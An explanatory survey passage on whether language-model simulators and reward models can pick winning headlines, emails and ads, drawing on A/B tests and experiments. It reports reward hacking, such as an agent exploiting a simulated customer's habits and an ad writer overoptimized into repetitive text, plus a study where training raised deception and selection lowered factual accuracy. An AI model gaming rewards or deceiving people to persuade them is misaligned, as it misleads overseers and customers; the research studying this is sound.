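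The shared errors became obvious when the researchers used the ensembles for reinforcement learning, which moves the output much further from the original. The share of an assistant's answers written as lists rose to about 50%, compared with 8% in the preference data, and summaries doubled in length. Every model in the ensemble rewarded these changes. Coste and colleagues' better results may be due to their artificial labels, because randomly flipped labels contain no consistent human quirk for all five models to learn.

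Enlarging the ensemble wouldn't remove biases that its judges share. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that a growing ensemble converges on whatever output its average reward favours, even if that average is biased.

In a later test, Afrin and Shihab had up to five reward models choose among 32 answers to each school maths problem. The small model that wrote the answers was right only 3% of the time. On average, the panel of five picked a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than a single reward model did. It still picked one for only 10% of the problems, although 37% had a correct answer among the 32. More elaborate ways of combining the scores did not clearly beat averaging them.

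### A more varied simulator

Making one simulator less predictable can also add variety. *LOGIGEN* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning to train a customer-service agent against customers all simulated by the language model DeepSeek-V3.2. One run set the simulator's temperature to 0.1, which makes its wording nearly the same every time, and the other set it to 1.0.

The agent trained with the predictable customers earned higher rewards during training than the agent trained with the more varied ones. When GPT-4.1 played the customers instead, the first agent's score on retail tasks peaked after 600 to 700 training steps and then fell sharply. Its score did not fall when DeepSeek-V3.2 played them, so it had apparently learned to exploit that model's habits. The second agent's score with GPT-4.1 held steady or improved, and eventually overtook the first agent's.

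A shop can't expect the same benefit from raising the temperature, because best-of-N doesn't train the writer over hundreds of steps, and in Cummins's simulations a higher temperature ruined the most accurate settings. Zeng and colleagues also tested their agents with another language model in place of people. Like a gold reward model, this hides any tendencies the two models share.

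## Simulated and real reactions to the same A/B tests

Past A/B tests can reveal mistakes that language models share, because the tests recorded real people's reactions. Researchers show a simulator the versions a company tested, hide the results and count how often it predicts the winner. The companies chose these versions before any simulator scored them, so the tests measure accuracy on ordinary candidates, not on the top scorers from a large search.

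### Upworthy's headlines

Much of the public evidence comes from the Upworthy archive. Matias and colleagues note that the box promoting the tested article was sometimes at the bottom of the page, so some visitors never saw the headline. This lowers the click rates of all versions in a test without favouring any of them.

The faulty randomization of 2013 and early 2014 may have affected 7,004 tests, or 22% of the archive, according to the team's 2024 correction. The team suspects that a web cache served one version at a time instead of mixing them. In the Upworthy Research Archive's *About the Archive*, the team says the problem did not materially change earlier findings, but discourages researchers from using the affected tests to confirm new findings.

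*LOLA* (Ye, Yoganarasimhan and Zheng, 2024) extracted 17,681 tests from the archive, containing 140,655 pairs of headlines. Click rates differed significantly, at the 5% threshold, in only 39,158 pairs, or 28%. In one test about fracking in New York, a headline mentioning Yoko Ono got 34 clicks from 2,734 visitors. The other two headlines got 19 from 2,639 and 15 from 2,675. Only the difference in click rate between the first and third headlines is significant, though the difference between the first and second comes close.

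### Asking a model or training it

Jung and An trained models on tests from before October 2014 and evaluated them on later ones, leaving out the period with faulty randomization. They took one pair of headlines from each later experiment with a significant difference, choosing the most clearly separated pair that had the same image and opening paragraph. This gave them 2,892 pairs from about two thirds of the experiments, and guessing would be right for 50% of the pairs.

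| Predictor | Pairs predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, asked which headline it would click | 53.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, asked which headline got more clicks | 72.1% |
| Simple classifier using words and word pairs, trained on past results | 69.4% |
| Simple classifier using sentence embeddings, trained on past results | 74.7% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, trained on clicks | 83.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on clicks | 86.5% |

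Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters, was barely better than chance when prompted before training but far better than Opus after training. This suggests that model size matters less here than information about what readers click. The model behind the 86.5% figure reads a test's headlines side by side. The version described earlier, which scores each headline alone and fits the click counts, reached 87.4%, which is not significantly higher.

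Better prompting did not close the gap. On a subset of 600 pairs, Opus got 70.2% right with a single answer and 73.7% with more reasoning and a majority vote over five answers. Claude Sonnet 5.5 improved from 62.8% to 71.2% on all the pairs when Jung and An showed it the ten most similar past pairs and their winners. They also cite Singh and colleagues, who found a similar gap for tweets. After seeing ten examples, GPT-4o picked the more-liked of two tweets from the same brand 60–62% of the time, compared with 76–81% for a smaller model trained on like counts.

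Memorized results probably don't explain why training worked. Given the first half of a headline, the untrained 8B model completed it exactly in 0.17% of cases, and it did not recall winning headlines more often than losing ones. Jung and An did not run this check on Opus, but if Opus had memorized winners, that could only have raised its score.

Training takes a lot of data. Accuracy was 77.8% with a quarter of the training tests (about 1,900) and 84.5% with half, so the result should be more encouraging for large publishers than for small shops. The trained models remained accurate on unfamiliar styles, however. Removing every pair containing a question mark from the training data had no measurable effect on accuracy for headlines with question marks.

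Ye and colleagues had found a similar gap with older models. GPT-3.5 did no better than chance, and GPT-4 got 57% right without examples and 60–65% with them. Models trained on the archive got 82–83%. The two studies used different pairs, so the rise from GPT-4's 57% to Opus's 72% only roughly indicates progress.

Picking the best headline in a whole test is closer to the shop's task. Jung and An's tests had about four headlines each, and the 87.4% model ranked the most-clicked one first 47% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. These figures include tests without a clear winner, where luck partly decided which headline got the most clicks, so even a perfect judge of appeal would score below 100%.

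### From pair accuracy to correlation

To compare these results with the normal model, one has to convert pair accuracy into a correlation. If scores and responses are jointly normal with correlation r, then the differences in score and response between two random lines also have correlation r. The two differences point the same way with probability

p = ½ + arcsin(r)/π.

Solving for r gives

r = sin(π(p − ½)).

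This conversion gives correlations of about 0.12 for the 8B model when asked, 0.64 for Opus and 0.91 for the trained 8B model. These are much too high, because the formula assumes random pairs and Jung and An chose pairs with clear differences. Opus did better when the differences were larger, getting 77.5% right in the third of pairs with the largest differences in click rate and 67.3% in the third with the smallest. Even the pairs in the smallest third had significant differences.

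A rough correction is to assume that the test pairs were the 28% with the largest differences in appeal, since Ye and colleagues found that 28% of pairs were significantly different. Lower correlations then produce the same accuracies in the normal model. The last column gives the normal model's true gain in standard deviations, which is 3.24 times the corrected correlation.

| Predictor | Pair accuracy | r if pairs were random | r if they were the clearest 28% | True gain, best of 1,000 |
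|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, asked | 53.7% | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.2 |
| Opus 5.5, asked | 72.1% | 0.64 | 0.35 | 1.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 86.5% | 0.91 | 0.59 | 1.9 |

The corrected correlations may still be too high, because Jung and An kept only the clearest pair from each experiment. Luck in the click counts lowers them slightly, since it sometimes makes the less appealing headline win. The estimated gains also assume that errors are normally distributed all the way to the top of the ranking, which can't be checked with these tests.

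### The penalty for question marks

Jung and An also examined which features of a headline influenced the predictions. In the real tests, headlines with a question mark tended to lose to those without one (a correlation of −0.17 between having a question mark and winning). When asked to pick the winner, the 8B model tended to choose headlines with question marks (+0.08). After the model was trained on clicks, the correlation for its picks was almost exactly the same as in the real tests.

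Opus got the direction right, with a correlation of −0.07, but recovered less than half of the penalty. It is less certain that Opus misjudges questions in particular, because a predictor that is right 72.1% of the time and makes errors unrelated to question marks would also show a correlation of about −0.08. But Jung and An's main check compared Opus with a trained classifier whose accuracy they had lowered to the same level, and in that comparison Opus did significantly undervalue the penalty. The evidence for a reversed preference in the small model is much stronger, because random errors can shrink a correlation but can't change its sign.

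The model may favour questions because it answers as people would in a survey, where readers may claim to like thoughtful questions that they don't click. Jung and An asked no people, so their study can't confirm this. The wording of the prompt was not the cause, because the 8B model still favoured questions when asked which headline had got more clicks. Wording did affect accuracy in three other models, which Jung and An asked both "which would you click?" and which headline got more clicks. All three did worse with the first question, by 2.5 to 10.3 percentage points. A shop therefore has reason to ask a prompted judge to predict what customers will do.

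It should also ask twice, with the order reversed. Even Sonnet 5.5 picked the same headline in both orders for only 72% of pairs.

### Behaviour that text does not predict

Training on behaviour did not always help. Jung and An also used viewing times for pairs of short videos of similar length, which an app had inserted at random into the same viewer's feed on the same day. Given the captions, the trained 8B model correctly predicted which video the viewer watched for longer in 56% of pairs, and Sonnet, when prompted, did so in 54%, which was not a significant difference. A caption may contain too little information about whether someone will keep watching.

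For predicting news clicks, a reader's history improved accuracy more than training did. The models had to pick the article someone had clicked from a list of up to five, and guessing would be right 22% of the time. On 1,000 lists, giving the models the reader's last ten clicks raised accuracy from 29% to 38% for Sonnet and from 31% to 40% for the trained model. On 3,000 new lists, again with the last ten clicks, Sonnet scored 38.6% and the trained model 38.1%.

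Training did help predict which videos got many likes per view. On 200 new videos, half from the most-liked quarter and half from the least-liked, the trained model classified 68% correctly from the titles, and Sonnet 59%. With written descriptions of four frames from each video, the trained model classified 78% correctly, and Sonnet 58%. But a recommendation system determined who saw these videos, so likes may reflect the audience as well as the content. In an earlier sample, title length alone was enough to classify 69% correctly, almost as many as the trained model's 72%.

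Subject lines resemble headlines more than video captions, since people see little else before deciding whether to open the email. But a subject line's text may not predict whether customers buy something or stay subscribed as well as it predicts opens.

### Surrogates and calibration

Naming the winner is enough to choose a line, but a shop may also want to know how much better the line is. Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing*, treat a model's forecast as a surrogate, a measurement that stands in for the outcome of interest. Medical trials do this when they use a laboratory result in place of a patient's later health. The surrogate doesn't have to equal the human response as long as the relationship between them is known. Learning that relationship is called calibration:

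1. The simulator forecasts the response to each version in past A/B tests.
2. A statistical model learns μ(x, s), the average human response to versions with forecast s and known background traits x.
3. The simulator forecasts two new versions, μ converts each forecast into an expected human response, and the difference is the estimated effect.

This gives the true average effect under two conditions. One is surrogacy, which requires the forecast and the traits to capture everything about the change that affects people. Suppose the simulator forecasts a 20% open rate for both a question and a statement, but customers' actual open rates are 18% for the question and 22% for the statement. Surrogacy fails because the forecast misses something about questions. If μ uses only the forecast, it converts both to the same number, and the four-point effect disappears. Calibration therefore can't remove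 an error that depends on the wording unless the traits include that feature of the wording.

Comparability means that μ stays the same for the new versions. A shop that has only sent lines with forecasts between 18% and 24% has no evidence of how lines with a 32% forecast perform, yet a large search is meant to find such lines. A random forest, one of the methods Persson and colleagues used, would give the new line much the same prediction as the highest-scoring lines in its training data.

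### Recovering the effect of a question

Persson and colleagues applied the method to 417 Upworthy tests in which one headline was phrased as a question and the other was not. They had GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, forecast each headline's click rate ten times and averaged the forecasts. They fitted the calibration on other tests from the archive, using headline length, calendar week and the number of versions in the test as the traits.

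| Estimate | Effect of a question on click rate (percentage points) | Share of the human effect |
|---|---|---|
| Human clicks | −0.116 | 100% |
| Raw forecasts | −0.045 | 39% |
| Linear calibration | −0.056 | 48% |
| Boosted trees | −0.072 | 62% |
| Random forest | −0.079 | 68% |

Persson and colleagues say the last two methods, which can fit curved relationships, close the gap, meaning that the remaining difference from the human effect is no longer statistically significant. The calibrated estimates still fall about a third short, and the human effect is uncertain, with a standard error of 0.024 points.

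The raw shortfall is probably not just noise, which would mostly cancel over 417 tests. Part of it may come from the prompt, which had the model predict how a Facebook user would react to the headline in a news feed. The archive's clicks instead came from visitors to Upworthy's own site, though many of them had arrived from Facebook.

Noise causes a different problem during calibration. If the forecasts for a version vary from one draw to the next, a linear calibration learns a weaker relationship than the real one, and multiplies the effect by

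R = V / (V + σ²/K).

V is the part of the variance in average forecasts that the traits don't explain, σ² is the variance between repeated draws, and K is the number of draws. If V and σ² are equal, using a single draw halves the estimated effect, while averaging ten draws preserves 91% of it and costs a shop very little.

A shop can test the calibration on held-out past experiments. If surrogacy holds, the calibrated forecasts should be right on average both for the new versions and for the old ones. On the Upworthy data, linear calibration failed this test, missing by 3.8 standard errors, while the two more flexible methods passed. But passing does not guarantee accurate forecasts for new kinds of changes. In one of Persson and colleagues' computer simulations, a calibration that did fairly well on familiar changes underestimated a new kind of change's true effect of 0.72 by 0.14.

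Spotify's *When Can LLMs Replace Humans in A/B Tests?*, a plain-language account of the research, calls the archive a near-ideal case because it contains thousands of tests that all compare short texts by clicks. Most companies have a mixture of experiments on layouts, prices and features. A calibration can also go out of date when the provider changes the language model.

Calibration is more useful for predicting the size of a gain than for choosing a line. Shrinking every forecast by the same factor, for example, keeps the same winner. Calibration can change the winner only if the calibration function μ also uses other traits of the lines, or if μ decreases at very high forecasts because lines with such forecasts did badly in the past.

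### Simulated tests at Amazon

Researchers at Amazon report more favourable results for prompted simulators. The persona panel built by Benomar and colleagues scored at best 15 out of 20 on clicks and 16 out of 20 on subscriptions, but these samples are small, and 15 out of 20 is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from about 51% to 91%. Benomar and colleagues had also tried three other question formats on the same tests, and the best of four formats will tend to do somewhat worse on new tests.

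They also removed tests with ambiguous outcomes, which made up more than half of the original candidates. This makes sense for checking a predictor, because an ambiguous test has no known right answer. But a shop can't know beforehand which of its comparisons will be ambiguous, so the predictor will be less accurate there.

The personas seemed to help. The same model without a persona was right in 9 of the 20 tests on clicks and 13 on subscriptions, while personas with only demographic details were right in 13 on clicks and 6 on subscriptions. In Maiorano's Upworthy study, personas made predictions worse, and the shopping records behind Amazon's personas may explain the difference. The comparison was not quite fair, though, because the model without a persona answered once per test and saw the designs in one order, whereas the panel averaged 935 answers with the order randomized, which cancels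 any preference for the design shown first.

Platform-specific records may not be necessary. Personas built from a public set of shopping histories correctly predicted 14 of the 20 tests on clicks and 18 of the 20 on subscriptions. Benomar and colleagues also cite SimAB, another simulator, which used invented personas and was right in 67% of 47 tests.

In *Can AI Agents Simulate A/B Test Outcomes?*, Hut and Masoero (2026) used a larger set of 67 past comparisons of marketing content at Amazon. For each comparison, they created 1,000 simulated customers, each based on a real participant, and asked them whether they would click on the old version and the new one. The simulation got the direction right 70% of the time, with a standard error of 6 percentage points.

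The base rate does not explain the simulator's 70% accuracy. The outcomes were split roughly evenly between improvements, harmful changes and inconclusive results, so always picking the new version would have been right about half the time. In the inconclusive third, the measured direction is mostly chance. If the simulator got half of those right, it must have got about 80% of the others right, which is close to what Benomar and colleagues found after removing ambiguous tests. The conversion formula gives a correlation of 0.59 for 70% accuracy, with a margin of error from about 0.25 to 0.84.

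The simulator was much worse at predicting the size of effects. Its average error was several times the typical real effect. When Hut and Masoero sorted the real and simulated results into "launch", "harmful" and "inconclusive", the labels matched in only 41% of cases, compared with 33% for guessing. Because the simulator exaggerated effects, it produced too few inconclusive results.

Hut and Masoero corrected the simulator's exaggerated effects with customers' behaviour from before each experiment. They simulated that earlier period with only the old version, compared the simulated clicks with the real ones, and used the relationship to adjust the forecasts for the experiment. In the 16 comparisons they tried, the squared error fell about 77-fold after they subtracted measurement noise. But most of the real effects were small, so predicting no effect at all would also have removed the exaggeration,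 and they do not report how that simple forecast would have done. Adjusting for how often customers click in general also does not help the simulator predict which version they prefer.

### Readers who react too easily

The exaggeration at Amazon is the opposite of Persson and colleagues' finding that raw forecasts were too small. The difference may come from how the question was asked. A model that estimates a click rate for one headline at a time can give nearly the same number to every headline. A simulated customer who sees two versions together can react to the differences between them, and may choose based on details that a real customer scrolls past.

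Simulated readers can react to changes that have no detectable effect on people. In *Can AI Debias the News?*, Feroz and Kunst (2026) had a language model replace emotive words in headlines from MSNBC, a liberal US broadcaster, with milder synonyms. 179 Republicans then rated the original and edited headlines. The edits did not change how trustworthy or complete they found the headlines, or how willing they were to consider the headlines' point of view. The edits did have a robust effect when six OpenAI models answered as similar people.

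In a second experiment, the model reframed the issue instead of only swapping words, and conservatives did respond more favourably. The simulated effects were mostly in the right direction but significantly too large for some ratings. Three of the six models also wrongly predicted that liberals would dislike the changes, and all six wrongly predicted a stronger effect on people who identified strongly with their political side.

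These errors can't come from a difference between what people say and what they do, because the human results were also ratings. The failure with synonyms is especially relevant to a large search, because many of the shop's 1,000 subject lines will differ by only a word or two. The simulator may predict a clear winner among them when customers would not notice the difference.

Uniform exaggeration would not change the ranking, but Chen (2026) found a more harmful pattern in *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away*. The study used 2,790 conversations between an AI sales agent and real customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, 793 of whom paid. At several points in a conversation, Chen gave a simulator the conversation so far and had it write the customer's next message. Another language model then classified the real and simulated messages by how close the customer seemed to buying.

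For customers who eventually paid, the simulated messages showed about as much readiness to buy as the real ones, but for customers who did not pay, they showed too much. Among these non-buyers, 25.1% of real messages expressed resistance, compared with 13.5% of simulated ones, and 21.9% of real messages weighed up the purchase, compared with 40.1% of simulated ones. For example, a real customer might say "not now" and stop replying, where a simulated one asks about the price. The simulation did not produce false purchases, so a check that only counted sales would have missed the problem.

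The study was not an A/B test, and a language model judged the messages, but Chen got a similar result with a different judge and with a different simulator. Telling the simulator that it could be uninterested or impatient reduced the overall bias but barely changed the gap between buyers and non-buyers, because the simulated buyers were now too reluctant.

This kind of error can change which message wins. After a sales pitch, 75% of simulated customers considered buying, compared with 45% of real ones. A shop that tested a pushy subject line on simulated customers like these would see interest from the customers most likely to delete the email.

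## Tests with real people of content chosen by a model

Past A/B tests can't show how a model's own favourites fare, so researchers have to show people the content the model chose and compare their reactions with reactions to something else. Comparing the model's pick with a random candidate from the same pool measures what selection added, while comparing it with human-written text also measures how well the generator writes.

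### Fifty emails at Meta

Lee and colleagues ran the test closest to the shop's problem. They sent 50 versions of a promotional email to 5.1 million recipients. Human copywriters wrote ten versions, and the other 40 came from the ranking and refining procedure described at the start, which keeps the top-scoring text out of ten in each run. If each of the 40 emails came from its own run, they were chosen from at least 400 texts. The ranker was a small reward model, built on a one-billion-parameter language model and trained on the same advertiser's past A/B tests. The researchers emailed recipients in three batches. In the first, every version went to the same number of people, and in the later ones, the versions that were doing well went to more people.

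The best AI-refined email had an open rate 45.1% higher than the best human one, but the ranker had placed it only 19th out of 50. The ranker's first choice finished 43rd, below the average human email.

A single pick is weak evidence of a ranker's quality, since a random pick would finish 43rd or lower 16% of the time. Lee and colleagues focus instead on recall, the share of winners that a slate of a given size contains. They define a winner either as an email that beat the average human email (22 did) or as one that beat the best human email (six did). The table compares the ranker's slates with the average random slate of the same size.

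| Slate | Beat the average human email (22) | Random slate | Beat the best human email (6) | Random slate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10 | 3 | 4.4 | 0 | 1.2 |
| Top 20 | 10 | 8.8 | 4 | 2.4 |
| Top 30 | 16 | 13.2 | 5 | 3.6 |

The ranker's top 30 contained 73% of the first group of winners and 83% of the second, and Lee and colleagues conclude that its recall is useful. But neither result is clearly better than chance. A random 30 of the 50 emails would include 60% of either group on average, and would match or beat the ranker 9% of the time for the first group and 22% of the time for the second. Even 60% may be too low a standard for the second group, the six best emails, because all six were AI-refined. Dropping the human emails and keeping 30 of the other 40 at random would include 75% of the six on average.

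At the top of its ranking, the ranker did worse than random choice would on average. None of its ten top-ranked AI-refined emails beat the best human one, whereas ten picked at random from the 40 would all fall short only 15% of the time. Lee and colleagues also simulated the test with smaller slates, and the averages imply that the ranker's top ten got about as many opens as the average human email, while its next 20 got about 8% more. Gui and colleagues showed that a larger search can do harm only if real performance falls at the top of the ranking, as it appears to here. With only ten emails at the top, though, the drop could be chance.

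These figures probably understate the ranker's skill. Each of the 40 emails had scored highest among ten variants, so the test excluded the variants that scored lower. If the ranker's scores correlate with open rates at 0.5 among ordinary variants, the normal model gives a correlation of only 0.32 among winners of ten, because the winners' scores fall in a narrower range. Human review may have narrowed the range further. A fairer test of the ranker would have included some of the rejected variants.

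### The best of 40 against the best of ten

The 45.1% figure comes from comparing the best of 40 AI-refined emails with the best of ten human ones. If the two kinds were equally good, the overall winner would be AI-refined in 80% of such tests. The six most-opened emails were all AI-refined, which would happen 24% of the time if authorship made no difference. Eight of the top ten were AI-refined, the same as their share of the emails tested.

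The size of the gap is harder to explain by the number of emails alone. The simulation's averages imply that the best human email beat the average human email by only about 2%. If the AI-refined emails had the same average and varied as little, the best of 40 would beat the average human email by about 3%, but the actual winner beat it by nearly 50%. Chance error in the measured open rates can't explain this either. If the three batches were equal in size, each email in the first batch reached about 34,000 people, enough to measure a typical open rate to within a few per cent of its value.

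Some of the AI-refined emails were therefore far better than anything the copywriters had supplied. The test can't show whether the copywriters would have written something similarly good if they had also produced 40 emails. If Meta had tested only ten of the AI-refined emails, picked at random, it would have had an 85% chance of including one that beat the best human email, but only a 25% chance of including the winner.

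Lee and colleagues repeated the procedure twice. In a push notification campaign with ten AI-refined texts and three human ones, the best AI-refined text led by 46.7%. In a second email campaign, with 25 AI-refined texts and seven human ones, it led by 36.2%. The large margins are better evidence than the three wins, because AI-refined texts outnumbered human ones in every test and would win all three 48% of the time if authorship made no difference.

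None of the three tests included texts the language model wrote without the ranker's help, so the gains might come from the ranker's guidance or simply from a language model writing a wide variety of texts, with real recipients then finding the good ones. All the reported gains are in engagement, and Lee and colleagues do not report whether the winning texts led to more purchases.

### Refinement that stops helping

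The evidence for the ranker's own contribution comes from an offline experiment that used a reward model in place of recipients. Lee and colleagues trained two reward models on A/B tests from different sets of advertisers. They used the first to guide the refinement and the second, held-out model to score the results. The table shows the average gain over the first drafts and the chance of beating a first draft, calculated from the held-out gain with the logistic formula for reward models.

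| Rounds of refinement | Gain, guiding model | Gain, held-out model | Chance of beating a first draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 0.317 | 0.355 | 59% |
| 2 | 0.330 | 0.221 | 56% |
| 3 | 0.277 | 0.160 | 54% |

The first round raised both models' scores. In the second, the guiding model's score rose slightly while the held-out model's score fell by more than a third, which is overoptimization if the held-out model accurately predicts how real people respond. By the third round, more than half of the initial gain was gone. Meta therefore uses a single round.

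After one round, the median text scored higher on the held-out model than 91% of first drafts. This is compatible with only a 59% chance of winning because the held-out model gives first drafts very similar scores.

The decline came after a few dozen texts at most, much sooner than in Gao and colleagues' experiments. Refinement optimizes more strongly than picking from a fixed set, because the language model is shown which texts scored well and writes more like them. The decline might have been earlier or steeper with real recipients, since both models learned from the same company's data and may share errors that hide part of it.

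### Choosing replies by predicted belief change

The largest test with a proper control group concerned political persuasion. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had UK adults rate their agreement with political statements on a scale from 0 to 100, discuss the issue with a language model that tried to persuade them, and rate the statements again. For some participants, the language model wrote several replies at each turn (at least 12 in one study and 20 in another), and a reward model chose which one to send. Other participants talked to the same language model without this selection.

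The researchers trained the reward model, a version of GPT-4o, on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much people's opinions would change. Unlike a prompted judge, it was trained on the same kind of human response that the experiment later measured.

Selection made two open-weight models from Meta's Llama 3.1 series 2.32 points more persuasive on average. The smaller one, with 8 billion parameters, moved opinions by about 9 points with selection, up from about 6 without it. That was at least as much as the much larger GPT-4o of August 2024. Hackenburg and colleagues also tried training the same models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations instead of using selection. This added 0.26 points, which was not statistically significant.

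Models that leading developers had already trained extensively gained less. Selection changed their persuasiveness by −0.08 points in the study with 12 candidates and by +0.80 points in the study with 20, for a weighted average of +0.63. The two studies also used different sets of models, so their results don't show that 20 candidates work better than 12.

Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the leading developers' models write more consistent replies, which leaves the reward model less to choose between. This fits the normal model, where the gain is proportional to how much the candidates differ in real quality. If these models' replies varied about a quarter as much as the Llama models', an equally accurate reward model would produce about a quarter of the gain, which is roughly what the researchers found. A shop whose language model writes 1,000 near-identical subject lines would likewise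 gain little from choosing among them. The researchers had the reward model choose only among replies written under the same persuasion strategy, and they expect that choosing across strategies would work better.

Picking the best of 12 replies causes only a small KL divergence, at most 1.6 nats. But the divergence adds up over successive replies, and conversations averaged seven turns, so selection could shift a typical conversation by up to 11 nats, as much as picking the best of about 160,000 complete conversations. The gains for the Llama models show that selection can still clearly help at this level of divergence when the reward model has learned from real changes of opinion.

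When the reward model chose the Llama models' replies, the share of factual claims that were accurate fell by 2.22 percentage points, and the number of claims per conversation rose by 1.15. A version of GPT-4o with web search rated the claims' accuracy, and its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers. The reward model's score depended on predicted belief change, so false claims lowered the score only if they made the reply less persuasive.

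False claims do not seem to explain why the selected replies worked. In a separate condition, Hackenburg and colleagues told the larger Llama model to use made-up information. This raised the share of inaccurate claims by 2.51 percentage points but did not make the model more persuasive.

### Images against a random selection

The Chinese shopping site Taobao has tested a model's choices against random ones. *Creative4U* (2025) describes a system that chooses advertising images from up to 100 AI-generated candidates per product. The developers trained its scorer, a 7-billion-parameter model that takes images and text as input, on about 7,000 pairs of images. Human annotators had predicted which image in each pair shoppers would be more likely to click, so the scorer did not learn from actual clicks.

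Selection has two stages. The scorer first compares every candidate with the image the product already uses, and about 12% of candidates win. It then compares every pair of these winners and ranks them by number of wins. For 100 candidates this takes about 166 comparisons, while comparing every pair from the start would take 4,950. The ten highest-ranked images go on to the site. With 100 candidates, about 12 pass the first stage, so the second stage removes only about two.

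In month-long A/B tests, the ten chosen images got 7.07% more clicks per view than ten random candidates. An existing selection method, which combines predictions from the images with feedback from shoppers, beat random choice by 4.67%. The chosen images also raised purchases by 2.48% over random choice, so they did more than attract idle clicks. The paper gives no margins of error.

Taobao normally uses a second ranker to choose which of the ten images each shopper sees. With that ranker switched on, the selector's advantage over random choice fell from 7.07% to 3.75%. The first selection matters less because the second ranker can make up for a poor selection as long as some of the ten images are good.

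### Messages chosen by a simulated audience

The scorers at Meta, at Taobao and in the persuasion experiments were all trained on human reactions or judgments. In *Improving Interpersonal Communication by Simulating Audiences with Language Models*, Liu, Yen and colleagues (2023) instead tested an audience simulated by prompting GPT-4. They wrote eight scenarios, such as an airline representative addressing the press after a plane crash and a company launching a phone. GPT-4 generated advice for each scenario and wrote 30 messages based on it. It then invented an audience, such as customers and journalists for the phone launch, and compared the messages in pairs from each listener's point of view. The message that won the most comparisons was selected.

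The researchers had 652 people in the UK rate, from 0 to 10, how well the messages would serve the speaker's goal. Each message received 20 ratings. The table compares the chosen message with the average of all 30, which is what a random pick would score on average. Its last column is pair accuracy, with ties counted as half right.

| Scenario | Average message | Chosen message | Pair accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
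| Plane crash | 6.03 | 7.95 | 63% |
| Product launch | 6.03 | 7.05 | 67% |
| Bargaining | 5.95 | 5.85 | 53% |
| Barista | 4.08 | 5.40 | 64% |
| Sharing secrets | 5.36 | 5.55 | 78% |
| Dating profile | 5.41 | 5.05 | 41% |
| White lie on a date | 6.75 | 6.70 | 43% |
| Marriage argument | 6.18 | 7.80 | 65% |

The chosen message was better than average in five scenarios and slightly worse in three, with an average gain of 0.7 points. Relative to the spread of messages in each scenario, the gain was about 0.9 standard deviations, or 42% of what a perfect judge would gain by picking the best of 30 in the normal model. The average pair accuracy of 59% implies a smaller gain, about 0.6 standard deviations, but with only eight picks the difference could easily be luck.

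GPT-4's accuracy in ranking pairs of messages was a poor predictor of how well its chosen message scored. It was most accurate in the scenario about sharing secrets, where it ranked 78% of pairs correctly, but its chosen message scored only 0.19 points above average. In the plane crash scenario, it ranked 63% of pairs correctly and chose a message that scored almost two points above average.

The bargaining scenario shows how a prompted audience's error can decide the winner. A customer wants a discount on a handmade vase, and one of GPT-4's suggestions was to offer the artisan publicity on social media in return. People rated messages with this offer 5.56 on average and the others 6.20, but the simulated audience picked a message with the offer. When Liu and colleagues removed the suggestion and reran the selection, the chosen message scored 6.60. They did so only after seeing the human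 ratings, which a shop relying on a simulated audience wouldn't have, so the improved result isn't a fair test.

Liu and colleagues also compared the picks with messages that GPT-4 wrote when asked directly, without the advice or the audience. The picks scored about 0.9 points higher on average. Most of this gain came from selection, since the 30 messages averaged only about 0.2 points above the direct answers. The researchers say the picks won in all eight scenarios, but in the ratings they list, the picks lost in two, the barista and the dating profile.

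Both this system and Taobao's compare candidates in pairs instead of scoring each one alone. Landesberg found that when a language model had to pick the better of two chatbot answers, scoring them separately captured 21.1% of the possible gain, while comparing them directly captured 61.2%.

### Training the writer on clicks

A company can also use the reward model to train the language model that writes the texts, instead of choosing among finished ones. Meta did this for a tool that suggests new versions of an advertiser's text, as Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025) report in *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*. Meta trained the reward model on about 7 million pairs of human-written adverts that differed only in their main text, using data on which advert in each pair had the higher click rate. It then used reinforcement learning to train a 7-billion-parameter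 language model to write texts that the reward model scored highly.

The reward model picked the better advert in only about 57% of new pairs, partly because the data are noisy. Some adverts had as few as 2,000 views, which at a click rate of 3% gives about 60 clicks, give or take eight. When two adverts are nearly equal, chance often decides which one gets more clicks, so even a perfect judge would get many of these pairs wrong. The reward model's correlation with real appeal is therefore probably higher than the 0.22 that the conversion formula gives for 57%.

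Even so, the trained model increased clicks. Jiang and colleagues randomly gave 34,849 US advertisers either the trained model or an earlier one that had only learned to imitate good adverts. Over ten weeks, advertisers with the trained model had a 6.7% higher click rate (roughly 3.3% instead of 3.1%). The 95% confidence interval for the relative increase runs from just under 1% to 13%.

Advertisers could edit or reject the suggestions, so their taste also affected the result. They also created 18.5% more versions of their adverts with the trained model, and Meta's delivery system favours the versions that do best. Some of the increase in clicks may therefore come from the extra versions, even if the average text was no better.

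The model was overoptimized during training, with the reward model's score still rising after the texts had become repetitive or irrelevant. The researchers also had to penalize length because the language model tended to write too much. To decide which version of the model to use, they monitored it with a second reward model trained on different data and had people compare a small number of texts. The 6.7% gain therefore comes from a model that people stopped optimizing in time, and does not show how the fully optimized model would have performed.

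Training against simulated customers has also improved people's reactions. *Moloch's Bargain* (2025) trained a language model to sell products to simulated customers. Real people then compared its product descriptions with the original model's and said which would make them more likely to buy. They chose the trained model's in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%), significantly more often than chance, but the study measured what they said they would buy rather than what they bought. The paper also reports that training increased deception in simulated markets.

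### Research ideas before and after the work

The search with the most generated candidates was for research ideas. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 4,000 short ideas on each of seven topics in language technology. The prompt listed earlier titles with an instruction to avoid repeating them, but software that compares meanings classed about 95% of the ideas as duplicates, leaving about 200 distinct ideas per topic. The share of new ideas kept falling as the model wrote more.

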